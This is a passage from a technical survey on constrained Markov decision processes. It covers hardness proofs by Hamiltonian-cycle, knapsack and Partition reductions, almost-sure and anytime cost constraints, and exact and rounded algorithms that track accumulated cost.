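Each visit to node 1 now earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The agent should visit node 1 as often as the budget allows. Every loop through node 1 that is shorter than $n$ steps is over budget, so the only feasible policies are those that follow a Hamiltonian cycle and those that never return to node 1. The optimal value is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle and 1 if it does not. Adding an edge from node 1 to an extra state that the process never leaves ensures that some policy is always feasible.

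This construction simplifies Feinberg's, which has no objective and requires the discounted number of visits to equal $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The simplified version keeps the "at most" half of this equality as the budget and replaces the "at least" half with an objective. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) restates Feinberg's original theorem. The equality and the flow equations define a polytope of occupancy measures, and the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle if and only if some vertex of the polytope has exactly $n$ positive entries that trace such a cycle.

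As in Filar and Lasserre's linear program, some vertices of this polytope randomize, so solving a linear program over it may miss the cycle. Eshragh and colleagues cite a theorem that describes these vertices exactly. Each one randomizes in a single state and combines a short loop through node 1 with a path that ends in a loop elsewhere. In their five-node example, the policy takes a three-step loop back to node 1 with probability $\gamma^2$ and otherwise leaves for good. Its discounted number of visits is

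$$\frac{1}{1 - \gamma^2 \cdot \gamma^3} = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^5},$$

exactly as for a Hamiltonian cycle through all five nodes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy returns with probability 0.81 and makes 2.442 discounted visits.

Sampling vertices at random does not easily avoid this difficulty. Eshragh and colleagues found that in random graphs, a single type of randomizing vertex accounts for most of the feasible bases (the sets of variables that determine a vertex) in expectation. They also tested extra linear constraints that remove many of these vertices when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and keep the Hamiltonian ones. A random search of this kind can still miss a Hamiltonian cycle and wrongly report that the graph has none.

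The hard instances do not need large numbers, because the budget does not have to be exactly $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. In the four-node example, any budget from 2.908 up to but not including 3.690 excludes the same loops, so a budget of 3 works. For a general $n \ge 2$, let $\gamma = 1 - 1/n$. The numbers of visits for loops of $n$ and $n-1$ steps then differ by more than $1/(2n)$, so some fraction with denominator $2n$ works as the budget. Every number in the instance is then a fraction with a small numerator and denominator, which makes the problem strongly NP-hard for stationary deterministic policies.

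Feinberg's paper proves in the same way that two further problems are NP-hard. Both have a weighted discounted objective, which adds up rewards discounted at different rates. The first problem is to find the best deterministic policy. The second is to find the best stationary policy, randomized or not, so a ban on randomization is not the only restriction that can make a constrained problem hard.

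### Why approximation fails for stationary policies

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the gap between the two possible optimal values in the simplified construction grows without bound. For a four-node graph with a Hamiltonian cycle, the optimum is 2.908 at $\gamma = 0.9$, about 25.4 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and about 250 at $\gamma = 0.999$. Without such a cycle, the optimum is always 1. Therefore, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimal value for stationary deterministic policies. The derivation below is based on the construction above, not quoted from the literature.

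Suppose that some polynomial-time algorithm always returned a feasible stationary deterministic policy worth at least $V^*/\rho$, for a constant $\rho \ge 1$. Given a graph with $n$ nodes, set $\gamma = 1 - 1/(2\rho n)$. Bernoulli's inequality gives

$$\gamma^n \ge 1 - \frac{n}{2\rho n} = 1 - \frac{1}{2\rho}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{1}{1-\gamma^n} \ge 2\rho.$$

If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the algorithm must return a policy worth at least 2. That policy is itself a Hamiltonian cycle, because no other feasible policy is worth more than 1. If the graph has none, the algorithm returns a policy worth 1. The algorithm therefore decides in polynomial time whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

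The argument depends little on the constant. Even $\rho = 2^n$ would work, since the number of digits needed to write $\gamma$ would still be roughly proportional to $n$.

Letting the algorithm exceed the budget by a fixed amount does not remove the hardness either. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a three-step loop makes about 33.7 discounted visits, 8.3 more than a four-step loop, so an algorithm allowed to exceed the budget by 5 would still have to find the Hamiltonian cycle. For any fixed allowance, one can choose $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that the difference exceeds it.

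The problem stays hard even if an algorithm is allowed an additive error of, say, half the maximum possible total, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ for an agent that earns 1 at every step. Showing this takes a small change to the construction, because a Hamiltonian cycle currently earns only about $1/n$ of that maximum when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Node 1 becomes a corridor of $9n$ states, each with a reward of 1, and only its entrance carries the cost. A Hamiltonian cycle now takes $10n - 1$ steps, so the budget becomes $1/(1-\gamma^{10n-1})$. An agent that follows such a cycle earns a reward on more than 90% of its steps. An agent that never returns collects at most $9n$ in total, a negligible share of $1/(1-\gamma)$ once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

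### What memory changes

The argument fails if the policy may depend on more than the current state. Suppose four nodes lie in a line, with edges in both directions between neighbors and node 1 at one end. This graph has no Hamiltonian cycle. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a budget of 2.908, a stationary deterministic policy can visit node 1 only at the start, because returning every two steps would bring the discounted cost to 5.263.

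An agent that knows the step number can do much better. Counting the start as time 0, it can visit node 1 at times 0, 2, 4 and 8 and then stay away. Between times 4 and 8, it walks to node 3 and back. Its discounted number of visits is

$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + 0.9^8 \approx 2.897,$$

which almost exhausts the budget. Under deterministic policies that depend on time, a value close to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ therefore no longer shows that the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle.

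An agent that remembers past random events can use them instead of randomizing its own actions. Suppose the three-item process first passes through a "heads" or a "tails" state, each with probability 1/2, and then continues as before. An agent with memory can take item 1 every time and item 3 only after heads. This deterministic policy has an expected cost of 4 and a value of 9, the same as the linear program's solution. A deterministic Markov policy can still achieve a value of at most 7, because by step 3 of the original process the state no longer indicates whether the process passed through heads or tails.

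The policy with memory is deterministic by definition, but it loses some of the predictability that motivated the restriction. An observer who did not see the coin cannot tell whether the agent will take item 3. In the medical setting, two patients with the same condition could receive different treatments because of an irrelevant difference in their histories, which may be no easier to explain than a random choice.

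Deterministic policies with memory are easier to approximate than stationary ones, even though they form a larger class. McMahan gives an FPTAS for them under an expected-cost limit, and says that whether they could be approximated in polynomial time had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's hardness proof. His scheme does not conflict with the argument against approximating stationary policies, because it searches a different class. Its policies choose actions based on both the state and the value still to be earned, so they can act differently in the same state after different histories. Finding the exact optimum in this class is still NP-hard by the knapsack reduction.

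Khonji's scheme returns deterministic Markov policies, and it requires that only a constant number of states at any given time share reachable future states. In the simplest case they share none, so the process branches like a tree and only one sequence of earlier states leads to each state. A deterministic agent then gains nothing from memory. When two branches merge, the best plans for the two branches may require different actions in the shared state. A policy with memory can follow both plans, but a Markov policy must use the same action for both branches, so they can no longer be planned separately.

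### Two limits make feasibility hard

With a single limit on expected cost, a feasible deterministic policy is easy to find if one exists. Backward induction finds a deterministic policy with the lowest expected cost, and McMahan notes that this takes time proportional to $HS^2A$ for $H$ steps, $S$ states and $A$ actions. If that policy exceeds the budget, no policy is feasible, randomized or not.

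This test fails when there are two limits, because the policy that minimizes one expected cost may exceed the limit on the other. Another version of the knapsack process, which needs no rewards, proves that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets two expected-cost limits is NP-hard. Taking item $h$ incurs $w_h$ of the first cost, with budget $W$. Skipping item $h$ incurs $v_h$ of the second cost, with budget $\sum_i v_i - V$, where $V$ is the target value of the knapsack instance. A deterministic policy meets the first limit if the items it takes weigh at most $W$. It meets the second if the skipped items are worth at most $\sum_i v_i - V$, so that the items taken are worth at least $V$. A feasible deterministic policy is therefore a solution to the knapsack instance.

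In the three-item example with $W = 4$ and $V = 8$, the second budget is $16 - 8 = 8$. The linear program's earlier solution takes item 1 and half of item 3, so it incurs 4 of the first cost and $5 + 2 = 7$ of the second, which is within both budgets. The best deterministic policy within the first budget takes only item 1 and leaves behind items worth 9, which exceeds the second budget, so no deterministic policy is feasible even though a randomized one is.

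Feinberg's original construction requires a number of visits to equal $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, which also amounts to two limits, one upper and one lower. Finding a stationary deterministic policy that meets both limits is equivalent to finding a Hamiltonian cycle.

Accepting a lower reward therefore does not make the problem easier when there are two limits. A polynomial-time algorithm that found a feasible deterministic policy whenever one existed, however low its reward, would solve Knapsack. Unless P = NP, any polynomial-time algorithm for the general problem with two limits must sometimes return a policy that exceeds at least one of them.

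## Limits that must never be broken: almost-sure and anytime constraints

The best randomizing policy in the three-item example earns 9, but in half its runs its cost is 5, which exceeds the budget of 4. If the budget were a vehicle's fuel, the vehicle would run out in half its runs. An almost-sure constraint excludes such policies by limiting the final cost of every run that can occur. An anytime constraint also limits the running total at every step. Under either constraint, finding the best policy is NP-hard even if the agent may randomize.

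### Why refuelling separates the two constraints

Suppose a car has a 4-unit fuel tank and must drive two roads, burning 3 units of fuel on each. A filling station adds 2 units, which counts as a cost of −2.

| Order of the trip | Running total | Almost-sure limit, $B = 4$ | Anytime limit, $B = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, road, station | 3, 6, 4 | Met | Broken |
| Road, station, road | 3, 1, 4 | Met | Met |

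The first trip ends within the budget, but the car runs out of fuel on the second road. Without the station, the two constraints would be equivalent, as they always are when no cost is negative, because the running total then never falls.

Even the anytime constraint doesn't fully describe a fuel tank. If the station comes first, the running total is −2, 1, 4, which stays within the budget, but a full tank has no room for two more units. McMahan and Zhu therefore also treat a more general constraint that keeps the running total after each step $k$ between a lower limit $L_k$ and an upper limit $U_k$. Setting every $L_k$ to 0 prevents overfilling. The almost-sure constraint is another special case, in which the limits before the last step are too loose to exclude anything.

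With negative costs, an almost-sure constraint can also require a minimum amount of something. If each delivery has a cost of −1 and the budget is −3, every run must include at least three deliveries. No policy can meet the anytime version of this limit, because the total would already have to be −3 or lower after the first step.

### The agent has to remember what it has spent

Under an expected-cost limit, a randomizing agent needs to know only the current state and the step. McMahan and Zhu give a two-step example in which such an agent loses everything under an anytime constraint. There is one state. At step 1 the cost is either $B$ or 0, each with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does. At step 2 the agent may take an item with reward $x$ and cost $B$, or skip it. (The first cost is random, but a process with fixed costs can imitate it by moving at random to a cheap or an expensive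 state.)

An agent that remembers the first cost takes the item only if that cost was 0. It never spends more than $B$, and it earns $x/2$ on average. A Markov policy has to take the item with the same probability $p$ in both cases. If $p$ is positive, the agent spends $2B$ with probability $p/2$, so $p$ must be 0 and the policy earns nothing. Because $x$ can be any positive number, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

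The linear program for expected cost does not find a feasible policy here either. It sets $p = 1/2$, which brings the expected cost to $B/2 + B/2 = B$ and the value to $x/2$. This policy has the same value and occupancy measure as the agent that remembers, but it has a cost of $2B$ in a quarter of its runs. Using a smaller budget as a safety margin does not help, because the resulting policy still sometimes takes the item at any budget above $B/2$ and has a value of 0 at $B/2$.

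Forgetting does not always do so much harm. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study an agent that may suffer at most $\Delta$ units of damage in any run. In their example, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A stationary policy that ever goes left has some chance of doing so more than $\Delta$ times, so the only feasible stationary policy goes right at once.

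Counting steps is enough to solve that example, but not a variant in which going left causes damage with probability 0.6. With $\Delta = 5$, an agent that knows only the step number has to stop after five moves to the left, because all five may have caused damage. An agent that tracks the damage can continue until it reaches the fifth unit of damage, which takes $5/0.6 \approx 8.3$ moves on average.

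If the original example instead limits the expected damage to 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It exceeds 5 units of damage in $(5/6)^6$ of its runs, or about a third.

Besides the current state and step, the agent needs to remember only the total cost so far. These three determine which continuations stay within the budget and how much reward they earn. The exact algorithms for these constraints add that total to the state.

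### Randomizing never helps

McMahan and Zhu prove that for every randomized policy $\pi$ there is a deterministic policy $\pi'$ that earns at least as much and whose running total never exceeds the maximum under $\pi$. In their proof, $\pi'$ chooses from the actions that $\pi$ takes with positive probability after each history. It picks the one with the highest expected reward from there on, assuming the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards.

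Every history that can occur under $\pi'$ can also occur under $\pi$, because $\pi'$ only takes actions that $\pi$ might have taken. The highest total that any run reaches therefore cannot rise. The value cannot fall, because at each history the best of the actions $\pi$ might take is worth at least their weighted average. Backward induction extends this comparison from the last step to the first.

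The proof works because an anytime constraint depends only on which histories are possible, not on how likely they are. The same is true of an almost-sure constraint, so the proof carries over. It fails for an expected-cost limit because moving all the probability to the most rewarding action may raise the expected cost. In the three-item example, the linear program's solution takes item 3 half the time, and always taking it raises the expected cost from 4 to 5.

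Under an anytime constraint with $B = 4$, that solution is infeasible. An agent in the three-item example can randomize only among the sets of items that fit the budget, which are the empty set and the three single items. Any mixture of them is worth at most 7, the value of item 1 alone.

If the original policy is Markov, so is the deterministic one, because the best action then depends only on the state and the step. Randomizing therefore cannot make up for an agent's lack of memory. In the two-step example, the best Markov policy earns no reward whether or not it randomizes.

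### The knapsack reduction for all policies

When the limit is on expected cost, the one-state knapsack process from the previous section proves hardness only for deterministic policies, because a randomized policy can take fractions of items.

McMahan and Zhu use the same process under an anytime constraint, and their proof covers every policy. If some policy is worth at least $V$ and never exceeds the budget, then by the derandomization lemma some deterministic policy does the same. The items this deterministic policy takes fit the knapsack and are worth at least $V$. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard even when the process has one state, two actions and no randomness. The costs are non-negative, so the result also holds for almost-sure constraints.

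The problem remains hard even if the agent must choose its action for every step in advance. It is also still hard if the tables are the same at every step, provided the process has more states than steps, so that a chain of states can replace the step number.

McMahan and Zhu describe this special case as NP-complete, since a list of items is a short proof that a good policy exists. When transitions are random, the problem may be harder than anything in NP.

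They also describe their work as the first formal study of anytime-constrained MDPs, but *Expectations or Guarantees?* (2014) had already proved a closely related problem NP-hard. In that problem, an agent minimizes the expected length of its path to a target, and no path that can occur may exceed a given length. The proof is a reduction from the $K$-th largest subset problem, which asks whether at least $K$ subsets of a collection of numbers each have a sum within a given limit.

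Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, give the example of a commuter who must always reach work within 60 minutes. Cycling always takes 45 minutes. Driving takes 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic. The best policy that meets the limit is to wait for the train and, after three delays in a row, go home and cycle. This takes about 37.3 minutes on average and at most 58, and the commuter has to remember how many delays there have been.

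The commuter's cost and objective are both measured in time, whereas a knapsack item's value need not be related to its weight. Without random delays, the commuter would only have to find the shortest path, which is easy. The commuter hardness proof therefore relies on chance events, while the knapsack proof relies on a conflict between rewards and costs.

### With two budgets, even a feasible policy is hard to find

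McMahan and Zhu's second hardness theorem concerns processes with two kinds of cost, each with its own budget. Deciding whether any policy stays within both budgets is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from Partition.

Given positive integers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the process has one state and $n$ steps. At step $h$ the agent has to charge $x_h$ to one of two accounts. Each account has a budget of half the sum of all the numbers. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the sum is 6 and each budget is 3. If the first number goes to account 1, there are four possibilities:

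| Accounts charged at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Total on account 1 | Total on account 2 | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 6 | 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 2 | No |
| 1, 2, 1 | 5 | 1 | No |
| **1, 2, 2** | **3** | **3** | **Yes** |

The other four possibilities are the same with the accounts exchanged.

The two totals add up to the full sum, so if one is below half, the other is above it. A policy that respects both budgets must therefore split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, and any such split gives a feasible policy. For 5, 1 and 2, each budget is 4, so no policy is feasible because the 5 alone exceeds either budget.

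Randomizing cannot help, because every run of a feasible policy must split the numbers into two sets with equal sums. Under two limits on expected cost, an agent could instead toss a fair coin for each number, and the expected total on each account would be exactly half the sum, whatever the numbers are. In the previous section, two expected-cost limits made feasibility hard only for deterministic policies.

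This result also rules out every approximation algorithm that never exceeds either budget. Such an algorithm must return a feasible policy whenever one exists, and finding one is already hard. The problem is therefore no easier if the algorithm guarantees only a millionth of the optimal value instead of 99%, or if it is allowed a huge additive error. McMahan and Zhu add a reward of 1 at the last step and give infeasible problems an optimal value of $-\infty$, so any algorithm with a finite guarantee on the value would solve Partition.

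The theorem does not apply to algorithms that may exceed the budgets. In this construction, doubling both budgets would make every policy feasible. The construction also relies on large numbers, since Partition is only weakly NP-hard.

### The optimal value jumps

McMahan and Zhu also prove that under an anytime constraint the optimal value is not a continuous function of the budget or the costs. Their example is a single item with reward $x$ and a cost of exactly $B$. If the budget falls or the cost rises by any amount, however small, the optimal value drops from $x$ to 0. The same thing happens in the three-item example:

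| Budget | Best value if every run must stay within it | Best value if only the expected cost must |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 4 | 6.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 4.9 | 7 | 10.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 11 |

With a budget of 4.9, an agent that takes item 1 gains nothing from the remaining 1.9 units, but another 0.1 would let it add item 3. A safety margin or a small error in measuring the costs can therefore greatly reduce the reward. With two budgets, a small reduction can also leave no feasible policy, as would happen in the Partition example if either account had a budget of 2.99.

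The optimal value is continuous in the rewards. Changing the rewards does not affect which policies are feasible, and if no reward changes by more than $\eta$, no policy's value changes by more than $H\eta$. An algorithm can therefore round rewards with little loss, but rounding costs may change the answer completely.

McMahan and Zhu conclude that standard methods such as linear programming cannot solve the problem. This is true of linear programs like the earlier one, where the budget appears only as the limit in one row, because their optimal value doesn't jump as long as they remain feasible. But a linear program can solve the problem if its states include the cost accumulated so far. The jumps alone don't make the problem hard, either. The value jumps in the three-item example even though all the costs are small whole numbers, and the knapsack table solves such instances quickly.

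### The safest policy is easy to find

With a single budget, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any policy is feasible. Let $W_h(s)$ be the lowest worst-case cost that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ at step $h$ onward. For an almost-sure constraint, backward induction computes it from

$$W_h(s) = \min_a \left[ c_h(s,a) + \max_{s' :\, P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0} W_{h+1}(s') \right], \qquad W_{H+1}(s) = 0.$$

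A feasible policy exists exactly when $W_1(s_1) \le B$, and the minimizing actions form one.

For an anytime constraint, $W_h(s)$ is instead the highest running total from step $h$ onward, and the recursion becomes

$$W_h(s) = \min_a \left[ c_h(s,a) + \max\left(0,\ \max_{s' :\, P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0} W_{h+1}(s')\right) \right].$$

The second formula includes the zero because refuelling later cannot undo a total that the agent has already reached. For the trip "road, road, station", working back from the last step, the first formula gives −2, 1 and 4 and the second gives −2, 3 and 6, so only the second shows that the car runs dry. McMahan shows that both recursions take time proportional to $HS^2A$, the same as for an expected-cost limit.

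The resulting policy needs no memory, because the cost already incurred is added equally to every continuation and so does not affect which one is safest. The method fails with two budgets, because in the Partition example the safest policy for one budget puts all the cost on the other.

These running times assume a fixed horizon. Randour and colleagues describe a similar recursion for an agent that must reach a target at an unspecified time. If all costs are positive, the agent gains nothing by returning to a state, so looking as many steps ahead as there are states is enough.

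Negative costs make the problem without a horizon harder. Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Shortest Paths and Weight-Bounded Properties in Markov Decision Processes*, study a version in which the agent must almost surely meet at least one of several conditions, each requiring it to reach a target with its accumulated cost within a bound. They prove that this is at least as hard as solving mean-payoff games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known despite long study. In these games, two players move a token around a weighted graph, one trying to raise the long-run average weight and the other trying to lower it. Randour and colleagues report that when there are several kinds of cost, which may be positive or negative, guaranteeing the limits in the worst case is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every instance.

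Castellano and colleagues use a recursion of the same kind for damage that is either 0 or 1 in each transition. It computes a minimal budget for every state and action, and a policy is feasible exactly when it never takes an action whose minimal budget exceeds what the agent has left. The recursion depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so an agent learning the process needs to see each possible transition only once.

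If every possible transition has a probability of at least $\mu$, then

$$\frac{1}{\mu} \log \frac{2S^2A}{\delta}$$

samples of each state-action pair are enough to see all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10 states, 4 actions, $\mu = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that is 968 samples per pair.

### Forbidden states

If an agent must never enter certain states, the whole problem, including finding the best policy, can be solved in polynomial time. Entering a forbidden state has cost 1, everything else has cost 0, and the budget is 0. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) calls this setting "flawless" and contrasts it with a relaxed one that allows some damage.

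The algorithm works backward from the last step, deleting every action that could lead to a forbidden state. If a state has no actions left at some step, it counts as forbidden at that step too. Ordinary backward induction then finds the best policy among the remaining actions. The agent doesn't need to track its accumulated cost, because that cost is always zero under a feasible policy.

The linear program from the expected-cost section also works for an almost-sure constraint with a budget of 0. A non-negative cost averages 0 only if it is 0 in every run that can occur, so the two constraints are equivalent at that budget. *Assured RL* (2020) uses the same fact to characterize safe policies as those with zero expected damage.

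The deletion method works for any number of budgets if all of them are 0 and no cost is negative, since the agent cannot take an action with a positive cost. The Partition theorem does not apply here, because its proof needs positive budgets.

### When a budget of 1 is hard

Discussing Castellano and colleagues' work, McMahan and Zhu remark that the problem is NP-hard "even with a budget of 1", so minimal budgets need not lead to an efficient algorithm in general. Unless P = NP, the remark does not hold in the setting of that work, which has a single budget and costs of 0 or 1.

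With 0/1 costs and a budget of 1, a feasible agent's total cost so far is either 0 or 1, so it needs only one plan for each case. Once the total is 1, the agent faces a forbidden-state problem, which backward induction solves. The solutions give the values of the situations the agent enters when it incurs its first cost, and these values can be used to compute the plan for a total of 0. A budget of $\Delta$ gives $\Delta + 1$ cases, and a budget of $H$ or more never restricts the agent, so the total work is polynomial.

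The hard instances need costs with many digits. Subsets of items with costs 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $2^{n-1}$ have $2^n$ different totals. The best action may depend on the total, so the agent may know which actions are safe without knowing which of them to take.

Dividing all costs by the budget turns any such instance into one with a budget of 1. In the three-item example, the costs become 3/4, 3/4 and 1/2, and the best policy is still to take item 1. The budget is now small, but the fractions take about as many digits to write as the original numbers.

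McMahan and Zhu's reduction from Partition uses another construction, which keeps the costs whole numbers but makes some of them large and negative. For the numbers 3, 1 and 2, the process begins with a compulsory cost of −6. The agent may then take items with costs of 6, 2 and 4, each with a reward equal to its cost. Every total cost is even, so a limit of 1 has the same effect as a limit of 0, and the chosen items can cost at most 6 in total. The agent can earn a reward of exactly 6 only if some of the original numbers add up to 3.

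McMahan and Zhu make the first item optional, give it a reward of −6 and ask for a total reward of at least 0. An agent that takes nothing also reaches that target, so their proof needs a small correction, such as making the first item compulsory.

If the number of budgets may grow with the input, the problem is NP-hard even when every cost is 0 or 1 and every budget is 1. The proof reduces from the independent set problem, which asks for the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edge between any two of them. Each vertex becomes a step at which the agent may take that vertex for a reward of 1. Each edge becomes a separate kind of cost with a budget of 1, and taking a vertex incurs 1 unit of cost for each edge that touches it. The agent therefore cannot take both ends of an edge, so the best policy takes a largest independent set. Because this construction uses no large numbers, the problem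 is strongly NP-hard.

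## Tracking the cost spent so far: exact and rounded algorithms

Under an anytime constraint, the agent has to remember only its total cost so far, so McMahan and Zhu add that total to the state. They then delete every action that could break the budget, which leaves an unconstrained MDP that backward induction can solve.

Putting the budget into the state predates McMahan and Zhu's work. Castellano and colleagues track how many more units of damage the agent may suffer. *Saute RL* (2022) treats the remaining budget as a new state variable and traces the idea to classical control methods. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists further versions, including one for limits on conditional value at risk (the average cost over a given worst fraction of runs). McMahan and Zhu add a way to list only the totals that matter and a bound on how many there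 are.

### Forward to find the totals, backward to find the policy

The method begins with the single pair $(s_1, 0)$, since the agent has spent nothing before step 1. It then works forward. Given the set $\overline{\mathcal{S}}_h$ of pairs that can occur at step $h$, the next set is

$$\overline{\mathcal{S}}_{h+1} = \left\{ (s',\, \bar c + c_h(s,a)) \;:\; (s, \bar c) \in \overline{\mathcal{S}}_h,\ \ \bar c + c_h(s,a) \le B,\ \ P_h(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \right\}.$$

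The condition in the middle deletes an action from a pair if taking it would push the total over the budget. Backward induction then computes the best value from each pair onward, using only the actions that remain:

$$\overline{V}_h(s, \bar c) = \max_{a :\, \bar c + c_h(s,a) \le B} \left[ r_h(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s' \mid s,a)\, \overline{V}_{h+1}(s', \bar c + c_h(s,a)) \right],$$

with $\overline{V}_{H+1} = 0$. If a pair has no actions left, its value is $-\infty$.

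In the three-item example with $B = 4$, the only total before step 1 is 0. Taking or skipping item 1 leads to totals of 3 and 0. From a total of 3, the agent cannot take item 2, because that would bring the total to 6, so the totals before step 3 are again 0 and 3. After step 3, they are 0, 2 and 3. The backward pass fills in the values, starting from the last row:

| Step | Total so far | Value of taking | Value of skipping | Best action |
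|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 + 0 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Take |
| 2 | 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 | Take |
| 2 | 3 | Deleted | 0 + 0 = 0 | Skip |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Take |
| 3 | 3 | Deleted | 0 | Skip |

The agent takes item 1 and skips the others, for a value of 7. While it acts, it only has to add up its costs and look up the current pair in the table.

The forward pass checks one step at a time, so it may keep pairs from which the agent cannot finish within the budget. Suppose item 3 is compulsory. An agent that has already spent 3 has no permitted action at step 3, so that pair has value $-\infty$. The backward pass carries this value to step 1, where it rules out taking item 1. The best policy now takes only item 3 and has value 4. If the starting pair has value $-\infty$, no policy is feasible.

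McMahan and Zhu prove that such dead ends never arise if every state has an action with zero cost. With a single budget, one could also remove them in advance. The previous section's recursion gives the lowest worst-case cost from each state onward, and the forward pass could keep only the pairs whose remaining budget covers that cost. With two budgets, no polynomial-time test can identify dead ends in general unless P = NP, because applying it to the starting pair would decide whether a feasible policy exists.

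The method needs little change for an almost-sure constraint. It checks the budget only at the last step and keeps totals above the budget until then. On the trip "road, road, station" with a 4-unit tank, it keeps the total of 6 after the second road, because the station brings it back down to 4.

### Cost diversity

McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity $D$ as the largest number of different totals that can occur at any one time, including the end of the run. In the three-item example, $D = 3$.

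The running time follows from a count. Each step has at most $SD$ pairs, and each pair has at most $A$ actions. An action leads to at most $S$ next states, and if its cost is random with at most $n$ possible values, it leads to at most $nS$ next pairs. Over $H$ steps, the forward and backward passes each take time

$$O(HS^2AnD),$$

and the finished policy takes $O(HSD)$ space. With the fixed cost tables used so far, $n = 1$. When costs are random, the method deletes an action if even one of its possible costs would break the budget.

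The time is therefore polynomial whenever $D$ is. If costs are non-negative whole numbers, every total lies between 0 and $B$, so $D \le B + 1$ and the method is pseudo-polynomial, like the knapsack table. But $D$ can be exponential. For example, if items cost 1, 2, 4 and so on, every subset has a different total.

A more general bound uses the number of digits in the costs. Suppose that every cost is a multiple of the same unit and takes at most $k$ binary digits to write in that unit. Each cost is then smaller than $2^k$ units in absolute value, so after at most $H$ steps the total lies strictly between $-2^kH$ and $2^kH$ units. That leaves fewer than $2^{k+1}H$ possible totals. With $d$ kinds of cost, the agent has to track $d$ totals at once, which gives

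$$D \le \left(2^{k+1}H\right)^d = H^d\, 2^{(k+1)d}.$$

For a fixed $d$, this makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in $k$. This means that an algorithm can solve it in time $f(k)$ multiplied by a polynomial in the input length, where $f$ may grow very quickly but the exponent of the polynomial does not depend on $k$. For an input of length 1,000 and $k = 10$, a running time of $2^k \cdot 1000$ is about a million operations, whereas $1000^k$ would be $10^{30}$.

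If $k \le c \log_2 |M|$ for a constant $c$, where $|M|$ is the input length, then $2^k \le |M|^c$ and the whole running time is polynomial. This holds when the largest cost, measured in the common unit, is at most polynomial in the input length.

The number of constraints has to stay fixed because it appears in the exponent of $H$. For costs of up to about a million units ($k = 20$) and a horizon of 100, the bound is about 210 million totals with one constraint and $4.4 \times 10^{16}$ with two. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable because the problem is NP-hard with many constraints, even when all costs are 0 or 1.

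McMahan and Zhu remark that their algorithms are polynomial in any real system because real computers use numbers of fixed precision, but the resulting bound is too large to be much help in practice. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, and for $k = 53$ and $H = 100$ the bound on $D$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$. Floating-point numbers also need not share a unit. For example, the costs 1, 2, 4 and so on each have only one significant binary digit, but their totals are all different. McMahan and Zhu say that the method can require a prohibitive amount of computation when $k$ or $d$ is large.

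Because the augmented problem is an ordinary MDP, an agent that does not know the transition probabilities can apply a standard learning algorithm to it. McMahan and Zhu show that, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{H^3SAD \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2}$$

samples are enough to find, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a policy within $\gamma$ of the optimal value (here $\gamma$ is an error tolerance, not a discount factor). The budget applies to the policy the agent ends up with. How to avoid overspending while still learning is a question they leave open.

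### Rounding the recorded cost

When there are too many totals, the agent can record its spending less precisely. In McMahan and Zhu's rounded version, the agent chooses a unit $\ell$ and rounds each cost down to a multiple of it before adding it to the recorded total:

$$\hat c_1 = 0, \qquad \hat c_{h+1} = \hat c_h + \ell\, \lfloor c_h / \ell \rfloor.$$

The algorithm then works as before, with the recorded total $\hat c$ in place of the true total $\bar c$. It deletes an action only if the recorded total would exceed $B$.

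Rounding down removes at least 0 and less than $\ell$ from each cost. After $h$ steps, the errors add up to less than $h\ell$, so

$$\hat c_{h+1} \le \bar c_{h+1} \le \hat c_{h+1} + h\ell.$$

The right-hand inequality implies that if the recorded total never exceeds $B$, the true total never exceeds $B + H\ell$. Choosing $\ell = \epsilon/H$ limits the overspending to $\epsilon$.

By the left-hand inequality, the recorded total is never higher than the true one, so any policy that stays within budget under the true costs also does so under the rounded costs. Since rounding the costs does not change the rewards, the best policy in the rounded problem is worth at least $V^*$. It may be worth more because it may overspend. In the terms of the first section, it is a $(0, \epsilon)$-additive bicriteria approximation.

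In the three-item example, a coarse unit of $\ell = 2$ makes each item appear to cost 2. With a budget of 4, the agent takes the two most valuable items, 1 and 2, for a value of 12. Their true cost is 6, which exceeds the budget by 2, well below the guaranteed maximum excess of $H\ell = 6$. With $\ell = 1$, rounding changes nothing, and the agent takes only item 1.

When costs can be negative, a total may fall so low that the agent could not reach the budget even by incurring the largest possible cost at every remaining step. The algorithm records all such totals as a single value, since the budget no longer matters for the rest of the run. Only totals between $B - Hc^{\max}$ and $B$ remain, where $c^{\max}$ is the largest cost. For $d$ kinds of cost, the number of recorded totals is at most

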